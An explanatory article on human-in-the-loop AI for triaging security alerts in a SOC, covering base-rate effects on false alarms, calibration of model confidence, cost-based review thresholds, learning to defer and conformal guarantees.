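# Human-in-the-loop AI in cybersecurity and the calibration of model confidence

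## Security alerts, the people who review them, and the ways AI can take part

Human-in-the-loop AI in cybersecurity is AI software that sorts, explains or acts on signs of a computer attack while people keep part of the decision. It mostly works in a security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches an organisation's systems and examines alerts. *11 Strategies of a World-Class Cybersecurity Operations Center* (2022), a handbook from the American non-profit research organisation MITRE, describes the SOC as the focal point for detecting, analysing and responding to incidents. An alert is a notice from a detection tool that some activity may be an attack. Large organisations receive far more alerts than their staff can examine, and most turn out to be harmless, so the SOC needs a way to choose which ones people should review.

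AI models now make some of those decisions. How far a team can rely on them depends partly on whether the models' confidence is trustworthy. A model's confidence is the probability it gives, as a number or in words, that its verdict is right. If that probability is reliable, the team can leave high-confidence cases to the model and review the rest. If it isn't, the model's high-confidence mistakes go through unreviewed.

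### One alert, from detection to containment

In an invented case, an account belonging to someone in the finance department logs in at two in the morning from a country where the company has no office, and starts copying files from a shared drive. The login and each copied file are events. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the current guidance of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines an event as any observable occurrence that involves computing assets. An incident is an event that actually or imminently endangers information or systems without lawful authority, or that breaks or threatens to break the law or security policy. Most of the work in a SOC is finding out whether particular events amount to an incident.

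Automated tools detect suspicious activity. Some monitor network traffic, others monitor laptops and servers, and a central system gathers the logs and applies rules to them. Stefan Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, a paper from 2000 that is still cited, distinguishes two strategies. Signature detection looks for patterns described in advance, so it is good at catching known attacks and poor at catching new ones. Anomaly detection flags whatever is unusual for a user or machine. It can catch a novel attack or a stolen password, but it also flags people doing unusual things for good reasons. The finance login would set off an anomaly rule.

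The alert then goes to triage, the first examination. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes a division of labour in which Tier 1 analysts do this work. The analyst might check whether the employee is travelling, whether the login passed a second identity check, and whether this account normally touches those files. If the answers are reassuring, the analyst closes the alert; otherwise, it is escalated to a Tier 2 analyst, who investigates what happened in what order, which other machines the intruder reached, and how the intruder got in. Tier 3 analysts do forensics and look for attackers whom no alert has revealed. Nelson and colleagues warn that a superficial search can leave an incident running undetected on other machines.

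Containment means stopping the incident from spreading, here perhaps by disabling the account and disconnecting the laptop from the network. Incident handlers usually do this, though senior management may reserve the decision to shut down a critical service. Nelson and colleagues advise organisations to write down which roles may disconnect or switch off equipment. Where an outside company runs the SOC, the contract must specify whether it may act or only report. Nelson and colleagues also suggest letting security software do some containment automatically, such as quarantining malware, provided that handlers can still choose and perform actions by hand. After containment, handlers and system administrators remove anything the attacker left behind and restore the systems.

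Large log systems handle tens to hundreds of billions of events a day, according to practitioner reports cited by Ndichu and colleagues, and nobody reads them all. Nelson and colleagues advise organisations to rely on technical filters to reduce events to a number people can view. The practical dispute is about how far the machine should keep deciding alone on the path from event to containment.

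### Why most alerts are false

A detector can err in two ways. A false positive is harmless activity judged to be an attack, and a false negative is an attack judged to be harmless. Recall, also known as the detection rate, is the share of attacks that the detector flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that are attacks. The false alarm rate, in Axelsson's sense, is the share of harmless events that set off an alert. Precision also depends on the base rate, the share of all events or alerts that are real attacks, so a false alarm rate of 0.1% does not mean that 99.9% of the alerts are real.

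Axelsson imagined a small site with a few tens of workstations, a couple of dozen users and one security officer who probably has other duties. Such a site could produce 1,000,000 log records a day. Two intrusions a day, each touching about ten records, would make 20 attack records in the million. Bayes' rule gives the probability that an alert is real:

P(attack | alert) = P(attack) × P(alert | attack) ÷ [P(attack) × P(alert | attack) + P(harmless) × P(alert | harmless)]

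Now give the site a detector that flags 99% of attack records and only 0.1% of harmless ones:

P(attack | alert) = (0.00002 × 0.99) ÷ (0.00002 × 0.99 + 0.99998 × 0.001) ≈ 0.019

Counting gives the same answer and is easier to follow. The detector flags, on average, 19.8 of the 20 attack records and one in a thousand of the 999,980 harmless records, or about 1,000. The officer therefore receives about 1,020 alerts, less than 2% of which are real attacks.

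Even if the detector caught every attack record, precision would still be only about 2%, because it depends almost entirely on the false alarm rate. For half of the alerts to be real, false alerts would have to fall to about 20 a day. With 999,980 harmless records a day, that is a false alarm rate of 0.002%, a fiftieth of the example's original rate.

| False alarm rate | Alerts a day | Share that are real |
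|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 10,020 | 0.2% |
| 0.1% | about 1,020 | 1.9% |
| 0.01% | about 120 | 17% |
| 0.002% | about 40 | 50% |
| 0.001% | about 30 | 66% |

Grouping the records reduces the officer's work, but most alerts are still false. If the detector judges blocks of ten records instead of single ones, the site has 100,000 events a day, two of them attacks, and a 0.1% false alarm rate produces about 100 false alarms. That is a tenth as many as before, but still only about 2% of the alerts point to real attacks.

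Robert Erbacher's 2022 paper for the US Army Research Laboratory, *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, assumes that an analyst handles 12 alerts an hour. At that pace, the 1,020 alerts need 85 hours of work a day, or about eleven people on eight-hour shifts, at a site where Axelsson assumed one part-time officer. In Erbacher's own example, a network receives 2.5 terabytes a day, or about 120 million packets an hour. A tool that wrongly flagged 0.37% of those packets would produce about 443,000 false positives an hour, enough to occupy nearly 37,000 analysts on every shift. No one would run a SOC packet by packet, and Erbacher grants that counting by session gives a less extreme result. The calculation is more useful as an illustration that an error rate can look low and still be far too high for practical use.

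The same arithmetic makes published test results hard to interpret in at least three ways. First, accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is close to meaningless here. In the worked case, a program that never raised an alert would score 99.998%, while the detector that finds nearly every attack would score 99.9%. Erbacher explains that accuracy gives equal weight to correctly ignored packets, which are worth nothing, and correctly spotted attacks, which are worth a great deal. Second, Erbacher found papers using "false alarm rate" for the share of harmless events that trigger alerts, the share of alerts that are false, and even the share of attacks missed. The same detector has a false alarm rate of 0.1% under the first definition and 98% under the second. Third, test data usually contain far too many attacks. Erbacher mentions one collection that is 40% attacks, and on such data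 the detector from the worked case would reach a precision of 99.8%.

Axelsson assumed the base rate and described the probabilities as subjective. Later measurements suggest that the assumption was not too pessimistic. Ndichu and colleagues cite a study of one large SOC in which only about 0.01% of daily alerts were related to true attacks, a much lower precision than in the worked case. Erbacher quotes a poll of executives by the security company FireEye that put false positives at only 52% of alerts. Part of the gap probably comes from different definitions of a false positive. For example, an alert about a malicious file that the antivirus program has already deleted is correct, even though no attack is under way. For estimating how often an analyst will find a live attack, records from one working centre seem better evidence than executives' estimates, although other centres may differ.

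In 2000, Axelsson found no experiments on how frequent false alarms affect security staff, and drew instead on studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and ships. Those studies suggested that most people stop trusting an alarm well before half of its signals are false. Axelsson predicted that at a precision of 2%, "no one will care less when the alarm goes off." Analysts have since described much the same thing in interviews, and Ndichu and colleagues list the habits that follow, such as skimming by severity score and writing rules that suppress whole classes of alert.

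### What a model's confidence has to get right

The base rate also limits an AI model that triages alerts, but less severely, because the detector has already raised it from 20 in a million to about 20 in a thousand. Suppose the model judges 95% of the real alerts correctly and 95% of the false ones. It passes on about 19 real alerts and 50 false ones, so more than a quarter of the alerts the analyst sees are real. It also closes about 951 alerts, of which on average one belongs to an attack, so 99.9% of its closures are correct. Whether that is good enough depends on which alert it wrongly closed and whether other traces of the same intrusion still reached the analyst.

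A bare verdict throws away information here, since the model may be nearly certain about some closures and close to guessing about others. Confidence puts that information back, if it is calibrated. Calibration is agreement between confidence and observed frequency: of the verdicts to which the model gives 80% confidence, about 80% are right. A model that claims 99% and is right 90% of the time is overconfident, and a team that trusted the claim would expect one error in a hundred closures and get ten. (There are several ways of measuring the mismatch, which the next section takes up.)

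Calibration alone is not enough. A model that labelled all 1,020 alerts harmless with 98% confidence would be almost perfectly calibrated but would never find an attack. It lacks ranking quality, which is how well a model scores attacks above harmless alerts, regardless of the exact scores. Conversely, a model that scored every attack at 0.51 and every harmless alert at 0.50 would rank perfectly but be poorly calibrated, because its scores wouldn't match the actual frequency of attacks. Good ranking is enough for a team that only wants to read the day's fifty most suspicious alerts, but a team that wants to close every alert with less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of being an attack also needs calibration, because its cut-off is a probability.

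The model may also make no decision on a case, which is called abstention. If the case then passes to a person, this is called deferral. Deferral depends on reliable confidence estimates, because an overconfident model defers too few cases and decides some itself that it misjudges. Even a well-calibrated model can lose its calibration through drift, which is change over time in attacks or normal activity that makes a model trained on older data less reliable. Drift can result from a new kind of malware or from a routine change, such as a new payroll system that copies files at night.

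### Four modes of automation

"Human in the loop" covers arrangements that have little in common. They are usually distinguished using a framework from research on cockpits and control rooms. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) identifies four functions that a machine can take over: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each can be automated to a different degree, on a ten-level scale from no machine assistance to a machine that acts without human input. Four modes from the middle and top of that scale matter most in a security operations centre (SOC).

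| Mode | The alert looks harmless | The alert looks like an attack | No analyst responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI advises | It recommends closing the alert | It recommends isolating the laptop | Nothing happens |
| The AI acts after approval | It prepares the closure and waits for a yes | It prepares the isolation and waits for a yes | Nothing happens |
| The AI acts unless vetoed | It closes the alert after a set delay | It isolates the laptop after a set delay | The action goes ahead |
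| The AI acts alone | It closes the alert at once | It isolates the laptop at once | The action has already happened |

The last column matters most on a busy night. The analyst may see the same screen under approval and veto, but the risks differ. An overworked team that must approve each action builds up a backlog in which a real attack may sit for hours, while one that can only veto actions lets some through without considering them.

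Human approval can also be a weaker safeguard than it looks because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice when it is wrong. An analyst who approves every suggestion within two seconds is formally in charge, but the outcome is the same as if the AI acted alone, with added delay and salary costs. Parasuraman and colleagues argue that automation changes what people do and does not merely replace it. The effect of a mode therefore has to be judged by watching people work with it rather than from its design document.

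A SOC can use different modes for different tasks. Software can gather the evidence on every alert, act alone on common malware, and ask for approval before changing anything on a production server. The SOC can also choose the mode alert by alert, with the AI acting where its confidence is high and deferring to a person where it is low. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, Ben Shneiderman (2020) objects to placing these modes on a single scale, because it implies that every step towards automation is a step away from human control. He treats automation and human control as separate dimensions and wants designs that are high on both. A team that writes the rules for closing alerts, samples the closed alerts every week and can reverse any of them does have a lot of control over an almost wholly automatic process. However, that control is over the policy, and the SOC still has to settle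 whether a person or the software decides each alert.

Closing an alert is an action, just as isolating a laptop is. Automatic closure, in which the model closes an alert without any person seeing it, means that nobody will investigate, and it can do more damage than a wrong containment. If the AI wrongly isolates a finance employee's laptop, the employee calls the help desk in the morning and someone fixes it. If the AI wrongly closes the alert, nobody but the intruder knows about the mistake, so nobody corrects it. The team can learn how often the model wrongly closes alerts only by examining a sample of them. A high rate of correct closures can also mislead, because so few alerts are real attacks that even a useless model would be right nearly every time. Closing the 1,020 alerts at random would be right 98% of the time.

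Automatic closure also predates current AI models, in the cruder form of blanket suppression rules. Ndichu and colleagues divide AI screening into four stages, the first of which removes probable false alarms before they reach the analyst's queue. A product that its maker describes as "assisting analysts" may therefore be acting alone on most incoming alerts.

### Why designers keep analysts in charge

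Designers who stop short of full automation usually give some mix of four reasons. *Outside the Closed World* (2010) is the best-known statement of the first two. In it, Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why machine learning was so little used in real intrusion detection despite its success elsewhere.

A model can learn that a login is unusual, but judging whether it is hostile often requires knowledge of the organisation that isn't in the data. The employee may be at a conference, or the company may be moving its files to a new supplier that week. Organisations also differ in what they allow. Sommer and Paxson called the distance between an anomaly report and its meaning to the people running the network a semantic gap. The argument is strongest for a model that sees only traffic, and it weakens as designers connect models to travel calendars, staff directories and past tickets. It also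 assumes that the analyst has this knowledge, which a contractor watching forty clients from another city may not.

Sommer and Paxson also noted that errors do more harm in intrusion detection than in online shopping, where a bad book recommendation matters little. Each false positive takes up an analyst's time, and a single false negative can give an attacker access to the whole organisation. A method accurate enough for recommending books may be far too inaccurate for detecting intrusions. This is a reason for particular caution about closing alerts automatically, but delay also does harm, because an alert that waits in a queue until the files are gone is effectively a false negative.

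Unlike most users of machine learning, defenders face opponents who study the model and adapt to it. Axelsson noted that an attacker can gradually train an anomaly detector to classify illegitimate activity as normal, and can vary known attacks to evade published signatures. In the US government tests that the same paper reviews, detection rates fell sharply on attacks that were new to the tools. Adaptation also worsens calibration, because attackers look for cases in which the model is confident and wrong. Attackers can deceive analysts too, but a trick that works on one model works on every copy of it.

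The last reason is accountability. Under the guidance from Nelson and colleagues, an organisation's leadership is responsible and accountable for cybersecurity risk, and roles should be set out in writing with enough authority to carry them out. Software cannot hold such a role, so a person has to answer for an automatic action that takes a hospital's booking system offline. This is a sound argument for making a named person responsible for every automatic rule, but a weaker one for having a person look at every alert, since a manager can answer for a closure policy without having read any of the alerts it closed.

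## How calibrated confidence can decide what a person reviews

A manager responsible for a policy on closing alerts automatically has to set a cut-off, the probability of attack below which software closes an alert without human review. The right cut-off depends on how much a review costs and how much damage it can prevent, and decision theory gives a short formula for calculating it. The formula works only as well as the probabilities used with it. In security, those probabilities have to be accurate near zero, where a team has the fewest real attacks to check them against.

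Below, p is the model's probability that an alert is an attack. An alert classified as harmless with 99.9% confidence has a p of 0.1%.

### Measuring calibration

Testing calibration requires a group of predictions, because a single alert either is an attack or isn't, and that outcome can't show whether the predicted probability was right. Bellotti and Zhao (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI*, give the example of a forecaster who puts the chance of rain at 70–80% on 50 days of the year. The forecasts would be about right if it rained on 38 of those days, but not if it rained on only 20.

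A reliability diagram repeats this comparison across the whole scale. The analyst sorts the predictions into bins (0–10%, 10–20% and so on) and plots one point per bin, with the average prediction on the horizontal axis and the observed frequency on the vertical axis. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. A point above the diagonal means attacks are more common in that bin than the model predicted.

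Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. It is the average vertical distance from the diagonal, with each bin weighted by its share of the predictions:

ECE = Σ (n_b ÷ N) × |observed frequency in bin b − average prediction in bin b|

where n_b of the N predictions fall in bin b. The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between each prediction and the outcome y, which is 1 for an attack and 0 for a harmless alert:

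Brier score = (1 ÷ N) × Σ (p − y)²

Lower is better for both. In the following invented example, three models score the same ten alerts, two of which are attacks.

| Model | Scores of the 2 attacks | Scores of the 8 harmless alerts | Ranking | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | both 0.6 | all 0.5 | perfect | 0.48 | 0.232 |
| B | both 0.2 | all 0.2 | none | 0 | 0.160 |
| C | both 0.5 | two at 0.5, six at 0 | good | 0 | 0.100 |

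Model A ranks alerts perfectly but is poorly calibrated, since none of the alerts it scores at 50% is an attack. Model B is perfectly calibrated but cannot rank alerts at all. B still gets the better Brier score because the score depends on both calibration and ranking quality, and A's poor calibration outweighs its advantage in ranking.

A team can repair model A by changing its scores of 0.6 to 1 and its scores of 0.5 to 0, which reduces its Brier score to zero. No such change helps model B, because it gives every alert the same score. Good ranking is therefore more valuable to start with, and a team with enough labelled alerts can calibrate the model afterwards.

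Expected calibration error (ECE) and the Brier score both make a useless model look good when attacks are rare. If one alert in a thousand is an attack, a model that assigns every alert a 0.1% probability of being an attack has an ECE of zero and a Brier score of about 0.001. A published score therefore means little unless it is compared with the score of that constant guess.

### Correcting the probabilities

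Temperature scaling is the simplest common repair for an overconfident model. Many classifiers first compute a raw score z and then convert it into a probability. Temperature scaling divides the raw score by a constant T, the temperature, before the conversion:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z/T))

The team picks the T that gives the best fit (usually the lowest logarithmic loss) on labelled alerts that the model did not see in training. A T above 1 pulls every probability towards 50%, and a T below 1 pushes them away from it. With T = 1.74, a p of 0.01% becomes 0.5%, 99% becomes 93%, and 50% stays where it was. The order of the alerts doesn't change, so temperature scaling cannot improve ranking. (A language model that merely writes "90% sure" supplies no raw score, although a team can rescale the written number in much the same way.)

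One constant can correct only one kind of error. If the training data were 40% attacks and the live alerts are 2% attacks, every probability is too high, and pulling them towards 50% makes most of them worse. Adding a constant to z corrects this kind of error. *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study of lung cancer patients, chooses the constant that makes the average prediction match the share of real events in a labelled pilot sample. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention* (Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal, 2026) uses two more flexible methods. Platt scaling fits a multiplier and a constant, and isotonic regression fits a rising step function of any shape, which requires more data.

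All of these methods learn mostly from the part of the confidence scale where the labelled attacks are. Few attacks appear among alerts that a decent model gives a 0.01% chance of being attacks, so the correction there is largely extrapolation.

### When an alert is worth reviewing

Suppose that the software closes an alert unseen. If the alert is an attack, the organisation suffers a loss L that a prompt response would have avoided, so closing costs p × L on average. If an analyst examines the alert instead, the team pays the cost of the review, r. The loss still occurs when the alert is an attack and the analyst fails to recognise it. With h as the chance of recognition, reviewing costs r + p × (1 − h) × L on average. Reviewing is cheaper when

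r + p × (1 − h) × L < p × L, which simplifies to p × h × L > r

The team should review any alert whose calibrated probability of being an attack, p, exceeds r ÷ (h × L). If a review costs $30 (r), an analyst recognises 80% of attacks (h), and catching an attack avoids a $50,000 loss (L), the threshold is 30 ÷ 40,000, or 0.075%. About one in 1,333 alerts with that probability is an attack, so the team spends about $40,000 on reviews for each attack and saves 0.8 × $50,000 = $40,000 on average.

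This threshold is low, which makes automatic closure hard to justify at some sites. At the small site in Axelsson's example, where about 2% of alerts are real, the expected benefit of reviewing an average alert is more than 25 times the cost. Closing an alert there is justified only if the model puts its probability of being real far below the average. In the large SOC where only 0.01% of daily alerts were related to attacks, reviewing an average alert is worth only $4, so there is a strong case for closing most alerts without review and using the model to find the exceptions.

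The inputs are less certain than they look. L covers only the loss that this review would prevent, so it shrinks if other alerts from the same intrusion will reach an analyst anyway, or if the files will be gone before anyone opens the queue. L also varies widely between machines. For a server whose compromise would cost $5 million, the threshold falls to 0.00075%. If software gathers the evidence first and cuts the cost of a review to $5, the threshold for an ordinary alert falls from 0.075% to 0.0125%, so more alerts are worth reviewing. The formula also leaves out the harm an analyst does by escalating a harmless alert, which a careful team would add to r.

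The value of h changes too. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) points out that most research on passing cases to people assumes human reliability is fixed, although fatigue and cognitive biases make it vary over time. If h drops to 0.4 late in a shift, the threshold doubles to 0.15%. The queue may also lower h, because operators who see mostly false alarms tend to stop taking alarms seriously.

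Suppose the model gives each of 1,000 alerts a 0.01% probability of being an attack when the true probability is 0.5%. The team expects 0.1 attacks on average among them and closes them all, but they contain about five. Reviewing the whole group would have cost $30,000 and saved about $200,000.

This mistake barely affects the expected calibration error (ECE). The predictions are off by 0.49 percentage points, so if these alerts make up a tenth of the total and the rest are perfectly calibrated, the ECE is about 0.0005. It can even be zero if errors within a bin cancel. Suppose another 1,000 alerts in the same bin have a p of 1% when the truth is 0.51%. The average prediction and the observed frequency across the bin are then both 0.505%. By contrast, a model that gives 60% to alerts that are attacks 90% of the time has a very high ECE but causes no wrong closures, because both numbers are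 far above the threshold. For a closure policy, the useful measurement is the number of attacks among the alerts just below the cut-off.

### A simulated test of cost-based advice

Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, tried a similar rule on security data. They propose that the analyst's screen show a calibrated probability, a simple uncertainty label and a recommendation that depends on how bad each kind of error would be. They weight a missed attack ten times as heavily as a false alarm, which gives a threshold of 1 ÷ (1 + 10), or 9.09%.

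They compared three screens on UNSW-NB15, a public collection of network traffic with labelled attacks, using two standard classifiers. No analyst took part. Each screen was a fixed rule that stood in for the analyst's behaviour:

| Simulated screen | Escalates when | Attacks missed (random forest) | False alarms | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | raw probability is at least 50% | 27,400 | 12,034 | 286,034 |
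| Raw confidence | raw probability is at least 70% | 27,509 | 7,681 | 282,771 |
| Calibrated, cost-based advice | calibrated probability is at least 9.09% | 77 | 18,007 | 18,777 |

The large drop in missed attacks can't be attributed to calibration alone, because the threshold changed at the same time. A model that escalates at 9% will miss far fewer attacks than one that escalates at 50%, whether or not it is calibrated. The uncertainty label had no effect in this test because the 9.09% threshold had already escalated all the doubtful alerts it was meant to catch, those with probabilities between 45% and 55%. The simulation also assumes that analysts who see raw confidence adopt a 70% cut-off, but nobody observed an analyst doing so. Chowdhury and Tanvir designed a study with 40 participants, 25 from a university and 15 practitioners, but left it for future work. The simulation does support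 the narrower claim that a default threshold of 50% is a very poor choice when misses do more harm than false alarms.

### A team with a fixed number of reviews

The rule so far assumes that the team can always buy another review for $30, but most teams can't add reviewers at short notice. If 300 alerts pass the threshold and the team can review only 100, it should rank them by p × h × L, divided by review time if that varies, and work from the top down.

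If the hundredth alert has a p of 0.4%, the working threshold has risen from 0.075% to 0.4%, and the last review of the day is worth 0.004 × 0.8 × $50,000 = $160. The next review would be worth nearly as much and cost $30. The difference is the value of extra capacity, which a manager can use to argue for another analyst. Each needless review now also displaces one worth about $160.

When every alert has the same h, L and review time, the order depends only on p, so ranking quality is enough. Calibration matters when the stakes differ. For example, an alert on an ordinary laptop might have a p of 1% and an L of $50,000, while one on a payment server has a p of 0.1% and an L of $2 million. Reviewing the laptop alert is worth $400 and reviewing the server alert is worth $1,600, so the server alert comes first. If the model wrongly gives the server alert a p of 0.01%, the estimated value of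 reviewing it drops to $160 and it falls behind the laptop alert.

Ndichu and colleagues recommend testing triage models on the number of alerts that analysts can handle in a day, using a measure that gives more credit for attacks ranked near the top of the list. They also recommend comparing the models with simply sorting alerts by severity. This kind of test suits a team with limited capacity better than measuring accuracy over the whole data set, because analysts won't read the alerts far down the list.

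The queue also changes during the day. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) makes the penalty for sending a case to an expert depend on how busy the experts already are, so the same alert might merit review at nine in the morning but not at noon. In *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024), Alves, Leitão and colleagues, most of whom work at the fraud-detection company Feedzai, criticise earlier research for neglecting features of real systems such as unequal error costs. A SOC can reasonably start with a fixed threshold, but should raise it when a backlog builds.

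### The reject option

The idea that a classifier should sometimes refuse to answer is older than machine learning in security. *Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) traces it to papers C. K. Chow published in 1957 and 1970. Suppose that the penalty is 1 for a wrong verdict and λ for a refusal. If the model's most likely verdict has probability q, answering carries an average penalty of 1 − q, so refusing is better when q < 1 − λ. If the penalty for refusing is a twentieth of the penalty for an error, the model should answer only when it is at least 95% sure.

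Security costs are lopsided, so Chow's single cut-off splits into two. The review threshold is the lower one, below which the software closes the alert. Above the upper one it contains the attack without asking. Let F be the cost of wrongly isolating a machine. Isolating at once costs (1 − p) × F on average, and waiting for an analyst costs r + p × (1 − h) × L, so acting alone is cheaper when

p > (F − r) ÷ (F + (1 − h) × L)

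If wrongly isolating a laptop costs $2,000 and the other figures stay the same, the upper cut-off is only 16%. For a production server where a mistaken isolation costs $100,000, it is 91%. The laptop cut-off is low because relying on an analyst who misses a fifth of all attacks is expensive. If the analyst recognises 99% of them, the cut-off rises to 79%. Analysts probably recognise more than 80% of the more obvious attacks, so 16% is likely too low. The calculation also assumes that isolation prevents the whole loss. Still, automatically isolating cheap, easily restored machines can make sense at probabilities well below 100%.

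Chow's rule is optimal only if the probabilities are correct, and it can fail on unfamiliar cases even when the probabilities were correct on past data. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues distinguish ambiguity rejection, where a case falls between two known classes, from novelty rejection, where the training data contain little or nothing like it. A cut-off on probability catches ambiguous cases, but it can miss a new attack technique, which may get a p of 0.01% even though it looks nothing like the training data. A SOC therefore needs a separate check for unfamiliar alerts.

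### Learning to defer

Chow's rule asks how sure the model is and ignores how good the person is. Learning to defer takes both into account. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* credits the approach to Madras and colleagues (2018) and to Mozannar and Sontag (2020). The survey *AI, Meet Human* (2024) writes its objective as a sum in which each case contributes only one term:

loss = (machine's loss, if the machine decides) + (person's loss, if the machine defers)

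Training looks for the classifier and deferral policy that minimize this sum. Suppose the model is right on 90% of suspicious logins and analysts on 98%, while for odd encrypted traffic the model is right on 60% and analysts on 55%. If reviews are free, the system should defer the logins to analysts and classify the traffic itself, even though the model is much less confident about the traffic. A confidence threshold would instead defer the traffic and keep the logins.

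Madras and colleagues trained the model to account for the human decision-maker's behaviour. Mozannar and Sontag treated "defer" as one more class the model can choose, and found a training objective that leads to the best deferral policy given enough data and a flexible enough model. The guarantee applies to cases like those in training and to the people whose decisions are in the training data. A SOC would need records of analysts' verdicts on many alerts that it later learned were malicious or benign, and staff turnover would make those records out of date. Mou and colleagues address part of the problem by giving the deferral policy a recent record of whether the expert was right.

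*Adaptive alert prioritisation in security operations centres via learning to defer* (Jalalvand, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) presents a learning-to-defer system for SOCs that keeps learning from feedback. A group of classifiers first gives each alert one of five priorities, from critical to normal. If an analyst has already judged an identical alert, the system reuses that judgement. Otherwise, a second model, trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards), accepts the priority or defers to an analyst. This model earns points for deferring an alert that the classifiers misjudged, from 1 if the alert is really normal to 9 if it is really critical. It loses 5 points for deferring an alert that they judged correctly and earns nothing for accepting a priority.

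On two public data sets, accuracy for critical alerts was higher than with the comparison methods, by 13–16% on UNSW-NB15 and 60–67% on CICIDS2017. Deferrals on UNSW-NB15 fell by 37%. But the experiments used the data sets' own labels in place of a human analyst, so they left out the human error, fatigue and delay that learning to defer is supposed to take into account.

Taken at face value, the rewards also favor deferring a possibly critical alert only when the chance that the classifiers misjudged it exceeds a surprisingly high 36% (5 ÷ 14). Letting a misjudged critical alert through carries no penalty. Jalalvand and colleagues note that users can change these values, and a SOC with costs similar to those in the review rule would need to change them.

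The share of cases a system defers to a person is a poor measure of its quality. *READY or Not* (2026) argues that this share does not show what happens to the deferred cases, so an evaluation has to include the human review.

### Conformal guarantees

Conformal prediction offers a guarantee that doesn't depend on the model's probabilities being calibrated. Li (2026), in *Non-Degenerate Risk Certification for Automated Security Decisions*, applied it to a task that follows detection, naming the technique behind an attack. The names come from ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attackers' methods. With 200 labelled attack alerts and a tolerated error of 5%, the procedure works as follows:

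1. For each labelled alert, compute a strangeness score, which is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct technique.
2. Sort the 200 scores and take the 191st smallest as the cut-off.
3. For a new alert, list every technique whose strangeness score is no higher than the cut-off.
4. If the list has exactly one entry, apply it automatically. If it is empty or has several, send the alert to an analyst.

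If the new alert is of the same kind as the labelled ones, its true score is equally likely to fall in any of 201 positions among them. Only ten of those positions are above the cut-off, so the list leaves out the correct technique at most 10 times in 201, or just under 5%. A poor model still satisfies this guarantee, but it produces long lists and sends most alerts to analysts.

Li tested six language models on three intrusion data sets at four limits on tolerated error. In 65 of the 72 combinations, the share of wrong automatic verdicts stayed within the limit in all five random splits. With a 5% limit, the system automatically named the right technique for 83.4% of attack alerts on average.

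The 5% limit applies to wrong automatic verdicts as a share of all alerts, including those the software passes on to a person. Software that never acts therefore meets the limit. In Li's tests, the model Gemma-2 9B acted on only 9.9% of the alerts in one data set and was wrong on 36.3% of those, yet its wrong verdicts made up 3.6% of all alerts, which is within the limit. To prevent this, Li also requires a minimum rate of action. If the software acts on at least 80% of alerts and the overall limit is 5%, at most 5 ÷ 80, or 6.25%, of its automatic verdicts are wrong.

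These tests include no harmless traffic. They only cover identifying which of at most four techniques was used in a known attack, so they cannot certify software to close alerts. That would require a guarantee that the software closes the alerts for no more than, say, 1% of all attacks that raise one.

An ordinary conformal guarantee doesn't provide that assurance, because it averages over all cases. In their lung cancer study, Li and colleagues derive that if the overall error limit is α and a share π of cases are real events, the guarantee covers at least 1 − α/π of those events. With a 5% limit and attacks making up 2% of cases, this lower bound is negative, so the software could close the alert for every attack and still meet its 95% guarantee.

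Something similar happened in their data, where about 23% of patients died within two years, the event being predicted. After a correction for the base rate, one model cut the share of patients who needed human review from 100% to 42.5%, partly by clearing 39% of the patients who went on to die. Overall coverage fell only from 91.7% to 91.0%.

The remedy is to calibrate attacks separately. Conformal risk control, which extends the method from missing labels to other kinds of loss, gives a simple version for closure. Take n labelled attacks and choose a closing threshold at which the software would close k of them, such that

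(k + 1) ÷ (n + 1) ≤ α

With 999 labelled attacks and a 1% limit, the threshold can let nine through. With 50, even a threshold that lets none through gives 1 ÷ 51, or about 2%, which is over the limit, so the software is not allowed to close anything. A 1% limit requires at least 99 labelled attacks, and a 0.1% limit at least 999. Many organisations have never confirmed that many, and attacks taken from public data may not resemble the ones they will face. In the lung cancer study, which had only 28 deaths, separate calibration cut wrong clearances to 1.7% of deaths but sent 95.6% of patients back for review.

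Singh and colleagues found the same pattern in 15 data sets on subjects such as card fraud, truck failures and medicine, though none on intrusions. With a 90% coverage target, the ordinary method covered 30.5% of rare cases, and separate calibration covered 92.2%. Their most cautious rule had the lowest reported cost, 0.021 per case, but deferred 71.9% of cases. If a review costs 0.5 units, one of the prices they consider, the reviews alone would cost 0.36 per case, so the reported figure evidently omits most of the cost of people's time. They also estimate that deferral stops being worthwhile once reviewers err in about 18% of cases, which is close to the 20% of attacks that the analyst in the worked example misses.

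Conformal methods do not clearly outperform a calibrated model with a well-chosen threshold. In one of Li's comparisons, at a 1% limit, an ordinary tuned threshold gave the same error and amount of correct automation. *Class-Conditional Conformal Triage for ICAO Face-Image Compliance under Class Imbalance* (2026), which concerns checks on passport-style photographs, reports that a calibrated classifier matched or slightly beat the conformal versions. The benefit of conformal methods to a SOC is a guarantee for finite samples, provided that its assumption holds.

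### Why drift and attackers break the guarantees

The assumption is exchangeability, which Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues explain as the condition that every ordering of the cases, old and new, is equally probable. If last month's labelled alerts were shuffled together with next month's, it should be impossible to tell which month each alert came from.

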